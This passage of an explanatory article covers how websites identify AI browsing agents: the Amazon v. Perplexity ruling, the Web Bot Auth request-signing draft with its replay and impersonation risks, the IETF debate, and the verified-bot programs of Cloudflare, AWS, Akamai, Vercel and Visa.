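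Kaba had relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges said that case was different because Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. They compared Comet with a browser extension whose maker was not liable for collecting data already on the user's computer. Ropes & Gray notes that Comet's assistant does more than the extension did, but Perplexity's servers likewise never contacted the website. The judges also worried that under Amazon's reading of the law, people could face criminal charges for using an AI browser.

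The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. Because they decided the case on the question of who accessed Amazon, they did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal. They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

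Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on September 21 that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. The August ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it would lose its basis if Amazon showed that they did. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing. As of late September, no court had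 reached a final judgment on whether Perplexity must identify Comet's assistant.

The dispute could also involve Amazon's customers, because they agreed to its Conditions of Use, which require agents to identify themselves. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's victory leaves its users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. He sees a danger in letting websites impose such restrictions by contract, because people could break rules they had never read just by visiting a site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly.

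Ropes & Gray concludes that an AI company's product carries less risk under the CFAA if the user's device contacts the website. A company that runs its agent on its own servers may fare worse in court under this law, even though it could publish the servers' addresses and so make the agent easier for websites to identify than one running on a user's device.

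## How a signed web request works: Web Bot Auth

A site can't verify an agent by its IP address if that address isn't fixed. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signed web requests, avoids this problem by having the agent sign each request and give the URL where the site can find the matching public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, describes the version that an IETF working group adopted in September 2026.

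Web Bot Auth signs requests with HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard that the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. The signer can choose which parts of a request to cover. A request often passes through several servers, and some of them add headers or rewrite parts of it, which would break a signature over the whole request. An early draft of the standard, *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), was written to allow for such changes.

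Signed requests are already routine on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. *Upgrading Fediverse Cryptography* (Prodromou, 2026) describes signing every request as the main authentication method there and advises administrators to move to RFC 9421.

### One request, signed and checked

The draft includes test vectors, which are worked examples with published keys that programmers use to test their software. In one of them, an agent sends a request to example.com, and its operator publishes its keys at signature-agent.test. The agent first composes the text that it will sign, which has three lines. The first line gives the host name of the site that the agent is visiting:

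`"@authority": example.com`

The second gives the address of the operator's keys:

`"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"`

The third line starts with the label `"@signature-params":` and then lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, which are the two lines above:

`("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2")`

Six details about the signature itself follow on the same line, in the order shown in this table, with a semicolon before each. All are required except the algorithm and the nonce.

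| Detail | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `created=1735689600` | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here midnight UTC on January 1, 2025) |
| `keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"` | A thumbprint of the public key |
| `alg="ed25519"` | The signature algorithm |
| `expires=4889289600` | Time after which the signature no longer counts (here December 8, 2124) |
| `nonce="n9p433xm+NJ3ph3upfBIGmsuwHw387YV7Q/F+6BSpGCVjYCqQw6rznNA8PVVLySrAWsv0hQtFioQb6E1YsauiA=="` | A number for one-time use |
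| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature |

The example stays valid for a century so that programmers can keep using it. For real requests, Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Software calculates the keyid from the public key with a hash function, which condenses any input to a short, fixed-length value, so the operator can't choose the keyid freely.

The agent then signs the text with Ed25519, which uses different arithmetic from RSA. We can again illustrate it with small numbers, replacing each power of 2 with its remainder after division by 23. Since 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1, the remainders repeat every 11 powers. Suppose the operator keeps 3 secret and publishes 2³ = 8.

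- To sign, the software picks a fresh secret number, say 5, and computes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. It hashes the 9, the public key and the text together to get a number, say 4. Then it computes 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which leaves 6 after division by 11. The signature is the pair 9 and 6.
- To check, the site hashes the same things, gets 4, and compares 2⁶ with 9 × 8⁴. The first is 64, which leaves 18. Since 8⁴ = 4,096 leaves 2, the second is 9 × 2 = 18, so they match.

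If someone changes the text so that it hashes to 5, the site computes 9 × 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 6, and rejects the request. Ed25519 uses points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 2, and no known method lets today's computers work out the secret number from the public one in practice. Its signatures are 64 bytes, a quarter the size of those in the draft's RSA examples, which helps when every request carries one.

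The agent sends the request with three extra headers:

- `Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"` tells the site where to find the operator's keys.
- `Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2") ...` repeats the contents of the third line, so the site knows which parts to check and how. The dots here stand for the six details in the table.
- `Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj6au3YgAMQL/RzmUlZE8QZLIaXGRpw985hWnwPfMxT228NMk6ehRS1PSl4e8PhbNZACSanGdhEwYCCg==:` contains the signature itself.

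The site, or the content delivery network in front of it, then proceeds as follows.

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is web-bot-auth and the signature hasn't expired.
2. If it has no stored keys for signature-agent.test, it fetches the key directory from a fixed path on that host, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. It does so over HTTPS, so the host's certificate confirms that the file comes from there.
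3. It picks the key whose label, "kid", matches the keyid in the request. In the example, the directory holds only one key:

```
{"keys":[{"kty":"OKP","crv":"Ed25519",
  "kid":"poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x":"JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs","use":"sig"}]}
```

4. It rebuilds the three lines from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against them with the public key, "x".

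If the owner of example.com sends the same headers to a bank, the check fails, because the bank rebuilds the text with its own host name.

The site classifies the request as verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified if the site couldn't get the information it needed, for example because the directory was offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep this category separate from the other two and to handle such requests with whatever bot checks they already use.

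### Why the identity is an address

After a successful check, the site has the address of the directory and a key from it. The address serves as the identity because it stays the same when the keys change. An operator replaces a key by adding the new one to its directory and removing the old one after a while. If a site identified operators by keyid instead, it would treat the same operator as a new one after every key change.

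A site can rely on the address only after it has fetched the directory and found the right key there. Until then, the address is text that the client chose, like a user-agent string, and sites must not base any rule on it. Otherwise a scraper could get a competitor blocked by sending many badly signed requests that contain the competitor's address.

An operator can also publish its keys in a file elsewhere on a host, which helps if it doesn't control the whole domain. But then the operator's identity is the address of that file, and a valid signature doesn't link the request to the domain's owner. On a hosting service where each customer has a folder, any customer could publish such a file. When sites compare these addresses, they ignore everything after a question mark, because an agent could otherwise create endless new identities by adding "?1", "?2" and so on.

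A site must store each key together with the address it came from. Suppose Mallory wants her scraper to pass as a search engine that publishes its keys at search.example. A shop admits the search engine but stores keys by keyid alone.

1. Mallory publishes her own key at mallory.example and sends the shop a properly signed request with that address. The shop fetches her directory and stores the key under its keyid, say M1.
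2. She sends a second request that gives search.example as the address and M1 as the keyid. She signs it with her own private key.
3. The shop looks up M1, finds Mallory's public key and checks the signature. The check succeeds, because Mallory did sign this exact text, including the line with search.example.
4. The shop treats the request as the search engine's.

The search engine can't notice this, since the shop never contacts search.example, and can't prevent it by changing its own keys. If the shop instead looks up the pair of search.example and M1, it finds nothing in its store, so it fetches the search engine's directory. M1 isn't there, so the shop doesn't attribute the request to the search engine.

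Mallory might also copy the search engine's public key to her own directory. Jonathan Hoyland, a contributor to the draft, warned the working group about this in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The copy doesn't let her sign anything, because she lacks the private key. She also can't claim the search engine's requests as her own, because the signed text contains search.example. The draft adds an optional safeguard in which the directory's server signs its reply with each key it lists, which Mallory can't do with a copied public key. The safeguard becomes compulsory when a site gets keys from someone else's list and wants to attribute requests to the operator's address.

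### Replaying a signed request

The signature in the test vector covers only the host name and the directory's address, the minimum that the draft allows. Someone who obtains the three headers can attach them to any request to example.com until the signature expires. If an agent signs a request to view a pair of shoes on a shop's website this way, a thief who copies the headers can use them to order a hundred pairs, and the signature will still be valid.

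HTTPS encrypts requests in transit, so an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi can't simply read the headers. But every server that decrypts a request can see its headers, and so can anyone who obtains a log that records them. Meunier and Major also warn about sites that use more than one content delivery network, since one network could replay an agent's requests to another.

An agent can limit the damage by signing more of the request. Each row of this table shows the effect of signing one part in addition to the minimum.

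| Part added | What a thief can still do with the headers on that host |
|---|---|
| None | Request any page, by any method, with any content |
| Method (GET to read, POST to send data) | Request any page, but only by that method |
| Path, such as /shoes | Request that page, with any search terms or options after the question mark |
| Full address | Request that exact address |
| Digest of the body | Send that exact content, to any page |

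A signature over the full address fails if a server along the way reorders the options after the question mark, as some do so they can reuse stored copies more often. An agent can avoid this by signing individual options instead.

To protect a request's body (the content it sends), the agent hashes the body, puts the hash in a header called Content-Digest and signs that header. The agent needs the complete body before it can send the headers, so it can't start uploading a large file while still reading it. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only read pages and have no body, but the digest seems essential for an agent that places orders.

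Meunier and Major advise against reusing one signature for many requests, because anyone who sees the signature can copy it. Some operators may want to reuse signatures to send less data. Browsers and servers compress repeated headers, so an identical signature is sent in full only once per connection, whereas a new signature must be sent in full each time.

A thief can send the same order twice even if its signature covers the method, full address and body. To prevent this, the signature must include a nonce, and the site must record the nonces it has accepted. The site can also refuse an unsigned request and ask the agent for a signature with a nonce, which adds a round trip.

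The site has to remember each nonce until the signature expires. If 1% of Cloudflare's 81 million requests a second carried a 64-byte nonce like the one in the test vector and expired after 24 hours, Cloudflare would have to store about 4.5 terabytes of nonces. With an expiry of one minute, it would need only about 3 gigabytes. Coordinating servers is harder than storing the nonces. A thief can send copies of a request to Tokyo and Paris at the same moment, so servers in both cities must check a shared record before they answer, which slows down every request. Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces and instead suggests an expiry of about one minute. A thief's software can still send many requests in that time.

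A site can reduce the work of checking signatures by verifying one and then giving the agent a cookie for its later requests. A thief can steal the cookie too, so the draft advises against letting it last longer than the signature or permit more than the signature covered.

An attacker can misuse the key lookup without anyone's signature. The client chooses the address the site will fetch, so it can point the site's server to a machine on the site's internal network that outsiders can't reach, to an enormous file, or to a server that replies extremely slowly. Sites therefore need to refuse internal addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch. They also must not follow redirects, which could lead from a harmless address to a forbidden one.

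### Stolen keys and outdated algorithms

A thief who steals the private key itself can sign new requests. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory. Web Bot Auth has no way to tell sites that a key has been revoked, so each site keeps accepting the stolen key until it next refreshes its stored copy of the directory.

One of the draft's sample directories sets the storage time for sites' copies at 86,400 seconds, or one day. If a shop fetched that directory at 9:00 on Monday and the operator removed a stolen key at 9:05, the thief could keep visiting the shop as the operator until 9:00 on Tuesday. A shorter storage time would shorten this period, but the operator's server would have to answer more fetches, and sites would depend more on that server being online.

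Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster measure. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a signature, but do little against someone who has the key and can create a new signature whenever the last one expires.

If a site can't reach a directory, it must not discard the keys it has stored. Without this rule, an hour-long outage at an operator could lock its agents out of every site whose copy of the keys expired during the outage. The rule may also help someone who has stolen a key and can keep the directory offline, because sites then can't fetch the update showing that the operator has removed that key.

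Both Ed25519 and RSA would fail against a sufficiently large quantum computer, which could derive the private key from the public one. Prodromou reports that the US National Security Agency has advised moving right away to post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand such a machine. Web Bot Auth is less exposed than encrypted mail, which someone can store now and decrypt once such a computer exists, because an expired signature is worthless. Once the official list of algorithms for HTTP signatures includes a suitable post-quantum one, operators can switch to it as they change keys. But the smallest signature in ML-DSA, the US government's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes, about 38 times the size of an Ed25519 signature.

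### Two signatures when an agent rents a browser

Some agents use a browser that another company runs in the cloud. Two parties then handle each request, and the site may apply different rules to each party. In the draft's example, Alice's agent publishes its keys at agent.alice.example, and the company that runs its remote browser publishes its own keys at browser.example.

1. The agent signs the method, host name and path of the request, along with the address of its own directory.
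2. The remote browser signs the same parts and the address of its directory. It also signs the agent's entries in all three signature headers.
3. The site checks each signature separately, with the keys from the directory that belongs to it.

The second step is needed because the agent's signature is a string of bytes that doesn't reveal which request it belongs to. If the browser signed only those bytes and the list of what they cover, someone could move all the headers to another request and the browser's signature would still pass. The browser must therefore also sign everything that the agent signed. If it has changed one of those parts, such as the path, it signs only its own version of the request and not the agent's signature.

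Two valid signatures show that the remote browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorized the browser company to act for it or that Alice wanted the page.

Cloudflare attributed the disputed daily requests to Perplexity, and Perplexity attributed them to BrowserBase. If BrowserBase and its customers had both signed the requests, Cloudflare could have counted how many came from Perplexity. However, a customer that wants to hide can leave out its own signature.

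### What the site still doesn't know

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from a certain directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for what it is trying to do. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this, because its designers intended it for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

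The protocol also doesn't identify the user. The working group's charter, announced in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), excludes authenticating users, scoring bots' reputations and detecting bots that don't use the protocol.

A signature can still reveal the user. If a hobbyist runs an agent at home, the agent's directory points to one person, and every site it visits can recognize that person. Meunier and Major recommend keys that stand for a company, a role or a piece of software rather than an individual. OpenAI can easily follow that advice, but it is much harder for the hobbyist, who may be the domain's only user.

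Signing is harder for agents that run on users' computers. An operator can't include its private key in a browser that millions of people download, because any of them could extract it and sign as the operator. The operator could instead keep the key on its servers and have them sign each of the browser's requests. Perplexity could probably do this for Comet, whose assistant already contacts Perplexity's servers at every step. If the servers sign the full address, they would receive the address of every page the assistant opens. Alternatively, each copy of the browser could have its own key, but then sites could track individual users by their keys.

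Most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major insist that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, a bot that doesn't support the protocol or a bot that wants to hide. The draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently or give them a reason to, but each site decides for itself how to handle them. If many sites admitted signed agents and challenged the rest, signing would become compulsory in practice. This possibility has worried some members of the working group since the group began.

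### Client certificates and the route to a standard

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed two methods, request signatures and client certificates. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, normally only the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. In mutual TLS (mTLS), both sides present one. Companies already use mTLS for secured systems where every visitor has a certificate.

If a site on the open web asked every visitor for a certificate, ordinary visitors would see a browser error that they couldn't understand or skip. Cloudflare's solution was a one-bit flag that an agent sets at the start of the connection to indicate that it has a certificate. The site then asks only clients that set the flag.

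With a client certificate, an agent proves its identity once per connection, so its requests don't need signature headers. The proof is tied to that connection, so a thief who copies it can't use it on another. But if a site uses a content delivery network, the agent's connection ends at that network and the site's own server doesn't receive the certificate. The network can forward a signature in a header to the server with the request.

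Cloudflare prioritized signatures because RFC 9421 was already a standard with several implementations. The flag relied on an IETF proposal that few programs supported, and Cloudflare had found software that handles encrypted connections harder to upgrade than software that handles requests. OpenAI was already signing requests from Operator, its browsing agent at the time.

The IETF's discussions began at a side meeting in Bangkok, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*, the request to form a working group. The agenda for a July 2025 session listed Meunier and speakers from the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI (IETF, 2025). The IETF approved the working group's charter on October 23, 2025, and expected the group to submit a finished specification by April 2026.

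At the meeting in Montréal on November 4, several participants asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. Among them was Eric Rescorla, who edited the current TLS standard. Brian Campbell suggested mTLS as a less burdensome approach. The chairs dropped the planned presentations of the proposals, and one chair, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

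Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, that checks which prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or block it. Gillmor also expected sites and hidden scrapers to keep fighting either way, which would leave Web Bot Auth as "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behavior and worried about independent operators with few resources. Meunier replied that the proposal was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet.

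A small operator can sign requests cheaply, since it needs only a domain, a key and some free software. But an address that is new to every site earns no privileges, and a large company will build a good record on thousands of sites much sooner. Mark Nottingham, who had proposed the working group, acknowledged at the meeting that accumulated reputations could lead to centralization. The group's charter commits it to addressing the effects on the web's openness.

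The criticism continued in 2026. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written on behalf of the digital rights group EFF, defended automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet. The working group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to Rescorla, for a rival proposal in which bots authenticate anonymously, and to Meunier, for signatures.

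The group adopted the signature draft on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That was five months after the April deadline, and Visa and Mastercard had already built payment schemes for shopping agents on the same signatures.

Adoption makes the draft the group's official starting point, but the text can still change a lot. Several examples in the September version conflict with the draft's own rules. The draft requires an expiry time, but both signatures in the remote-browser example lack one. It also requires a signature and its directory address to have the same label, but the test vector labels them "sig2" and "agent2". A sample directory lists the test vector's public key under a different keyid, although the keyid depends only on the key. These errors are easy to fix, but programmers who copy the examples may write software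 whose requests stricter sites reject. Some agents still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header without a label, which sites may accept.

The draft expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group replaces it first. The IETF met again in San Francisco from November 14 to 20, 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes identifying AI agents as a recurring theme there, in sessions on login standards, software identity and delegating tasks to agents. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for.

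## Programs that admit signing agents: Cloudflare and Visa

A shop learns from a valid signature where the agent's operator publishes its keys. The shop's owner probably already has an opinion about admitting an agent whose keys are at chatgpt.com, but if the address is unfamiliar, someone has to find out who runs the agent and how it behaves. Few shops have time to do that for every agent that visits. Content delivery networks and payment companies now offer to do this work. Operators apply to them, and each company keeps a list of approved agents that its customers can use to decide which to admit.

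### Cloudflare's verified bots

Cloudflare's current policy, *Verified bots*, requires a bot to identify itself in a way that Cloudflare can check, using a Web Bot Auth signature, a published address list with a stable user-agent string, or reverse DNS. The bot must also follow robots.txt and keep to a reasonable request rate, and Cloudflare must not have caught it evading site owners' wishes or attacking sites.

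An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. Operators used to submit IP ranges or host names, which staff checked by hand, for instance to confirm that the addresses belonged to the right network. Since July 2025 an operator can submit the address of its key directory instead, and Cloudflare promised these applicants quicker approval in *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025). Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* requires the directory's server to sign its reply with every key the directory lists. The draft standard makes this optional, but Cloudflare wants to prevent anyone from copying another operator's directory and registering it as their own.

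In August 2026 Cloudflare extended the form. Laxman writes in *BotBase for Operators* that an operator now declares everything its bot does (such as indexing pages for search and training models), how much of the content it keeps or republishes, and whether other people can direct the bot. Software then checks whether the bot is already on the list, whether its user-agent string could be confused with another bot's, and whether the claimed proof of identity works. If the bot passes these checks, Cloudflare can list it at once, and staff review only the doubtful cases. Cloudflare automated the review because the number of new bots submitted each year had grown about sevenfold since 2023.

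All these automatic checks concern identity. Software can test a signature in a moment, but it can't find out from a form whether a crawler declared as a search indexer will also feed a training set. Cloudflare has to judge that from the bot's traffic, so the rules for removing a bot matter as much as the rules for listing it. Grounds for removal include:

- traffic that doesn't match the declared purpose
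- addresses on the operator's list that other services also use
- a break-in at the operator's addresses, or security holes it hasn't fixed
- an AI crawler that ignores a site's request to wait between visits.

Cloudflare may remove all of an organization's bots from the list if the organization breaks the policy repeatedly, or follows it with one bot while violating it with another. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list in 2025 over the undeclared client described earlier.

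Until July 2026, Cloudflare's default settings let every verified bot in. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that verification now only makes a bot eligible for access. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, but whether a verified bot gets in depends on what it does and which kinds of bots the site allows.

### Why agents got a category of their own

Cloudflare wrote its original rules for bots like GPTBot, which does one repetitive job for one company. If GPTBot misbehaves, OpenAI is responsible. A browsing agent does whatever its user asks, so the same software may book a flight and later copy a competitor's price list. Knowing that the operator is reputable therefore helps a website much less in judging the agent's next request.

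In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced "signed agents". *The age of agents* defines a signed agent as one that is generally directed by an end user, has its requests signed by the platform that runs it or its browser, and complies with a Cloudflare policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block) and two services that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Unlike the other three, Goose was designed to run on the user's own computer, where an operator can't safely keep a private key that all copies share.

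Cloudflare classified its Browser Rendering product as a signed agent because it rents remote browsers to developers, who can send them anywhere. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which produces security reports on web pages, uses Browser Rendering's browsers but qualified as a verified bot because it has its own signature and Cloudflare directs its traffic.

Cloudflare has since merged the two lists and kept the distinction as a label. Only its operator controls a "direct" bot, while many different people can operate an "intermediary". Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified and as an intermediary.

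Site owners at first had few ways to use the signed-agent category. Lee promised enterprise customers a setting for signed agents as a group. Since July 2026 every customer, including those on free plans, can separately allow or block AI traffic for search, training and agents. But the agent setting covers both fetchers like ChatGPT-User and agents that control a browser. An owner who wants to allow fetchers but block browser-controlling agents needs rules for individual bots, and the searchable database of the bot identification numbers for those rules is for enterprise customers.

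Cloudflare blocks agents and training crawlers by default on pages with ads, for domains that join on or after September 15, 2026. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. A shop without ads is unaffected, but on a recipe site with ads that joins after that date, the default will block even a properly signed agent from those pages unless the owner changes the setting.

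Cloudflare is also testing a way for an intermediary to tell a site who is behind a request. The intermediary adds a header such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`, so a site that admits OpenAI can admit the request even though it arrived through another company's platform. The site has to trust the intermediary to write the header honestly. Two signatures, as in the draft's remote-browser example, would give the site stronger evidence.

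### One ChatGPT agent request at Cloudflare

Willison published the headers of a ChatGPT agent request that passed through Cloudflare on August 4, 2025. Without the signature, a site would have had little to distinguish the request from an ordinary browser's. The user-agent string was that of Chrome 138 on a Mac. The source address wouldn't have helped much, since the address of a similar request examined in Arcjet's *User agent strings to HTTP signatures* belonged to Cloudflare's shared network and not to OpenAI.

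The signature covers the host name, the method, the path and the address of OpenAI's keys. Cloudflare has published the following procedure for such a request.

1. Cloudflare looks for the three signature headers. The one for the key directory contains "https://chatgpt.com".
2. It looks up the keyid, which begins with "otMqcjr17", among the keys that operators have registered. If an applicant submits a key that is already registered, Cloudflare has the applicant supply another, so a keyid should lead to only one operator.
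3. It compares the current time with the expiry time. The agent signed at 20:53:58 UTC and set the signature to expire exactly one hour later. The request reached the website's server about two seconds after signing.
4. It confirms that the tag is "web-bot-auth".
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with OpenAI's public key.
6. It marks the request as coming from ChatGPT agent and applies the site's rules for that agent.

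If a step fails, Cloudflare falls back on its older methods of recognizing bots. A broken signature alone therefore doesn't get a request blocked, but an agent with Chrome's user-agent string and a shared IP address has little else to identify it.

The request also contained a nonce, but none of these steps checks it, so anyone who copied the headers could have requested the same page under ChatGPT agent's name until 21:53:58. With the one-minute lifetime that Cloudflare considers long enough for most requests, the copy would have stopped working at 20:54:58. Requests that the ticket seller SeatGeek and the security company Castle captured in the same month also had a one-hour lifetime, so OpenAI's choice was deliberate. The risk is modest as long as the agent mostly reads pages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page that uses the agent's new name, notes that at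 launch the agent could not log in to websites or pay.

An agent that follows the newest draft of the standard may fail Cloudflare's check. In the September 2026 draft, the header with the directory's address includes a label, as in `agent2="https://signature-agent.test"`. In its August instructions, Cloudflare asks for the older form, which has no label, and warns that verification will fail with the newer one. Operators who want to reach Cloudflare's customers have to send the older form until Cloudflare updates its software.

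### AWS, Akamai and Vercel

Three other large providers, Akamai, AWS and Vercel, check the same signatures but do different things with the result. AWS is Amazon's cloud business and sells a website firewall called AWS WAF. Vercel hosts websites.

| Provider | Evidence of identity it accepts | Default for an agent with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Signature, address list or reverse DNS | Blocks it on pages with ads, for domains that join from September 15, 2026 |
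| AWS WAF with Bot Control | Signature, or documented addresses and names | Lets it in |
| Akamai | Signature, among other methods | Leaves the choice to the customer |
| Vercel | Signature, address or reverse DNS | Lets it in |

AWS gives signatures the most weight. Its Bot Control rules, which cost extra, block AI bots by default, even those that AWS has verified by their IP addresses. A valid signature exempts a bot from this block. AWS introduced the exemption in November 2025, at first only for sites that use CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network (AWS, 2025). A site can therefore block an AI company's crawler that visits from a published IP address while admitting the same company's signed agent.

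Like Cloudflare, AWS has doubts about bots that end users can direct. It labels these bots separately even when it can verify them, and applies the same rules to them as to unverified bots. For agents on Amazon's own platform, Bedrock AgentCore, AWS also adds a code that stands for the customer's account. If one customer's agent floods a site with requests, the site's owner can block that account and still admit other customers' agents. AWS can do this because it runs both the agents' platform and the firewall. A different firewall would receive only AgentCore's signature, which in late 2025 was the same for all its customers.

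Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that Akamai checks the signature on its own servers and adds the request to its category of validated bots. The customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it. OpenAI's help page tells Akamai customers to create a category for the agent and set it to "Allow". This takes a few minutes, but a site owner will do it only after learning that the agent exists.

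Sites on Vercel admit nearly all visitors by default, because both of the relevant rule sets are off until the customer switches them on. Vercel's *Bot Management* explains that one of them gives a JavaScript test to visitors that don't behave like browsers, which verified bots skip. The other can block known AI bots. In *Vercel Web Bot Auth Use Cases*, a presentation to the IETF, Gowrie described the company's stance as neutral, with Vercel confirming who a bot is and the customer deciding whether to admit it.

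### Registries and agent cards

A site that doesn't use any of these providers can fetch a directory and check a signature itself. What it lacks is a list of agents worth admitting. In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed a simple format for such lists, called registries, together with the AgentCore team. A registry is a text file with one address per line:

```
# Agents that may browse our catalog
https://bot1.example.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
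https://gateway.example.com/v1/signature-agent-card
```

Anyone can publish a registry. For example, a library association could list research crawlers, and its members could load that list alongside one from a security company. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare demonstrated this with Caddy, a free web server program, which imported several registries and checked requests against all of them. Cloudflare also publishes its own list in this format, so a site can use it without becoming a Cloudflare customer.

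Each line leads to an operator's keys or to a Signature Agent Card, which works like a business card for the agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, specify what a card can contain. A shopping agent's card might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://shoefinder.example/agent",
  "client_name": "Shoe Finder",
  "contacts": ["mailto:help@shoefinder.example"],
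  "jwks_uri": "https://shoefinder.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ShoeFinder",
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
}
```

The first line is the card's address. A site that fetches the card must confirm that this line matches the address it used. It then gets the operator's public keys from the address labeled "jwks_uri". The last three entries are the agent's name for robots.txt, what starts its requests, and its expected traffic. Here a user starts each request (a crawler's card would have "crawler" in this entry), and the expected traffic is an average of 10 requests a second with peaks of 100.

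The operator writes all the entries on the card itself. A site can test some of them, for instance by counting requests, but it can't see whether a user started each request. The card is most useful to a site owner who already trusts the operator and wants to set a sensible limit or complain to the right person. To decide whom to trust, the site still relies on whoever maintains the registry.

Registries could also help with stolen keys, which sites may otherwise keep accepting until they refresh their copy of the operator's directory. Under the proposal, a registry's maintainer can send subscribers a signed notice when it removes an agent, and each site then downloads the registry again to confirm the removal. But this service is optional, and sites have to arrange it separately with the maintainer. The proposal is also unfinished, as the June 2026 version has an entry for how a site can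 slow an agent down but doesn't specify what to write there.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A shop can lose more to a fake customer than a publisher can to a fake reader, and it also wants to know more about its real customers. In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare and which uses the same signatures. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how it works. Suppose a Visa cardholder asks an agent to buy running shoes.

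1. Before any of this, the agent's developer has registered the agent with Visa, and Visa has put its public key in a directory that Visa hosts.
2. The agent opens the shop's catalog. It signs the request with a fresh nonce and the tag "agent-browser-auth", which means that it is only looking.
3. Cloudflare, acting for the shop, takes the keyid from the request and finds the key in Visa's directory. It checks the times, the nonce, the tag and the signature.
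4. When the agent is ready to pay, it signs a new request with another nonce and the tag "agent-payer-auth". Cloudflare repeats the checks.

The tag is part of the signed text, so the check fails if a thief copies the signature from the catalog request and changes the tag to the one for paying. A shop can therefore let registered agents browse freely and apply stricter rules at the checkout. Lohe and Allen's sample request has the ordinary tag "web-bot-auth", which their procedure would reject, so developers should follow the procedure instead.

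Here Cloudflare does check nonces, so a second copy of an order fails even if the signature hasn't expired. Keeping a record of used nonces is much easier here than for all signed web traffic. If shopping agents sent a million requests an hour with 64-byte nonces, and each signature lasted an hour as in the sample, Cloudflare would need to store about 64 megabytes of nonces. Servers in different cities still have to share the record, which can add a slight delay, but that is easier to accept at a checkout than on every page of a newspaper's site.

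Unlike the ordinary signature, Visa's protocol also lets the shop link the agent to a consumer. According to Cloudflare (2025), the shop can determine whether the person has an account or has bought there before. It can then apply a loyalty discount or show the right shoe size, as it would for a logged-in customer. It could also use this information to set a higher price. Daniel Gillmor had raised this problem at the IETF with his price-checking bot, and an agent that compares prices for a known cardholder is even more exposed to it. The shop can also tell the agent how it wants to be paid, for instance through a normal guest checkout or with a token that stands in for the card number.

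A valid signature at the checkout doesn't prove that the cardholder wanted these shoes at this price. But under the program, a payment company knows both the agent's developer and the cardholder, which should help the shop when a customer disputes the charge.

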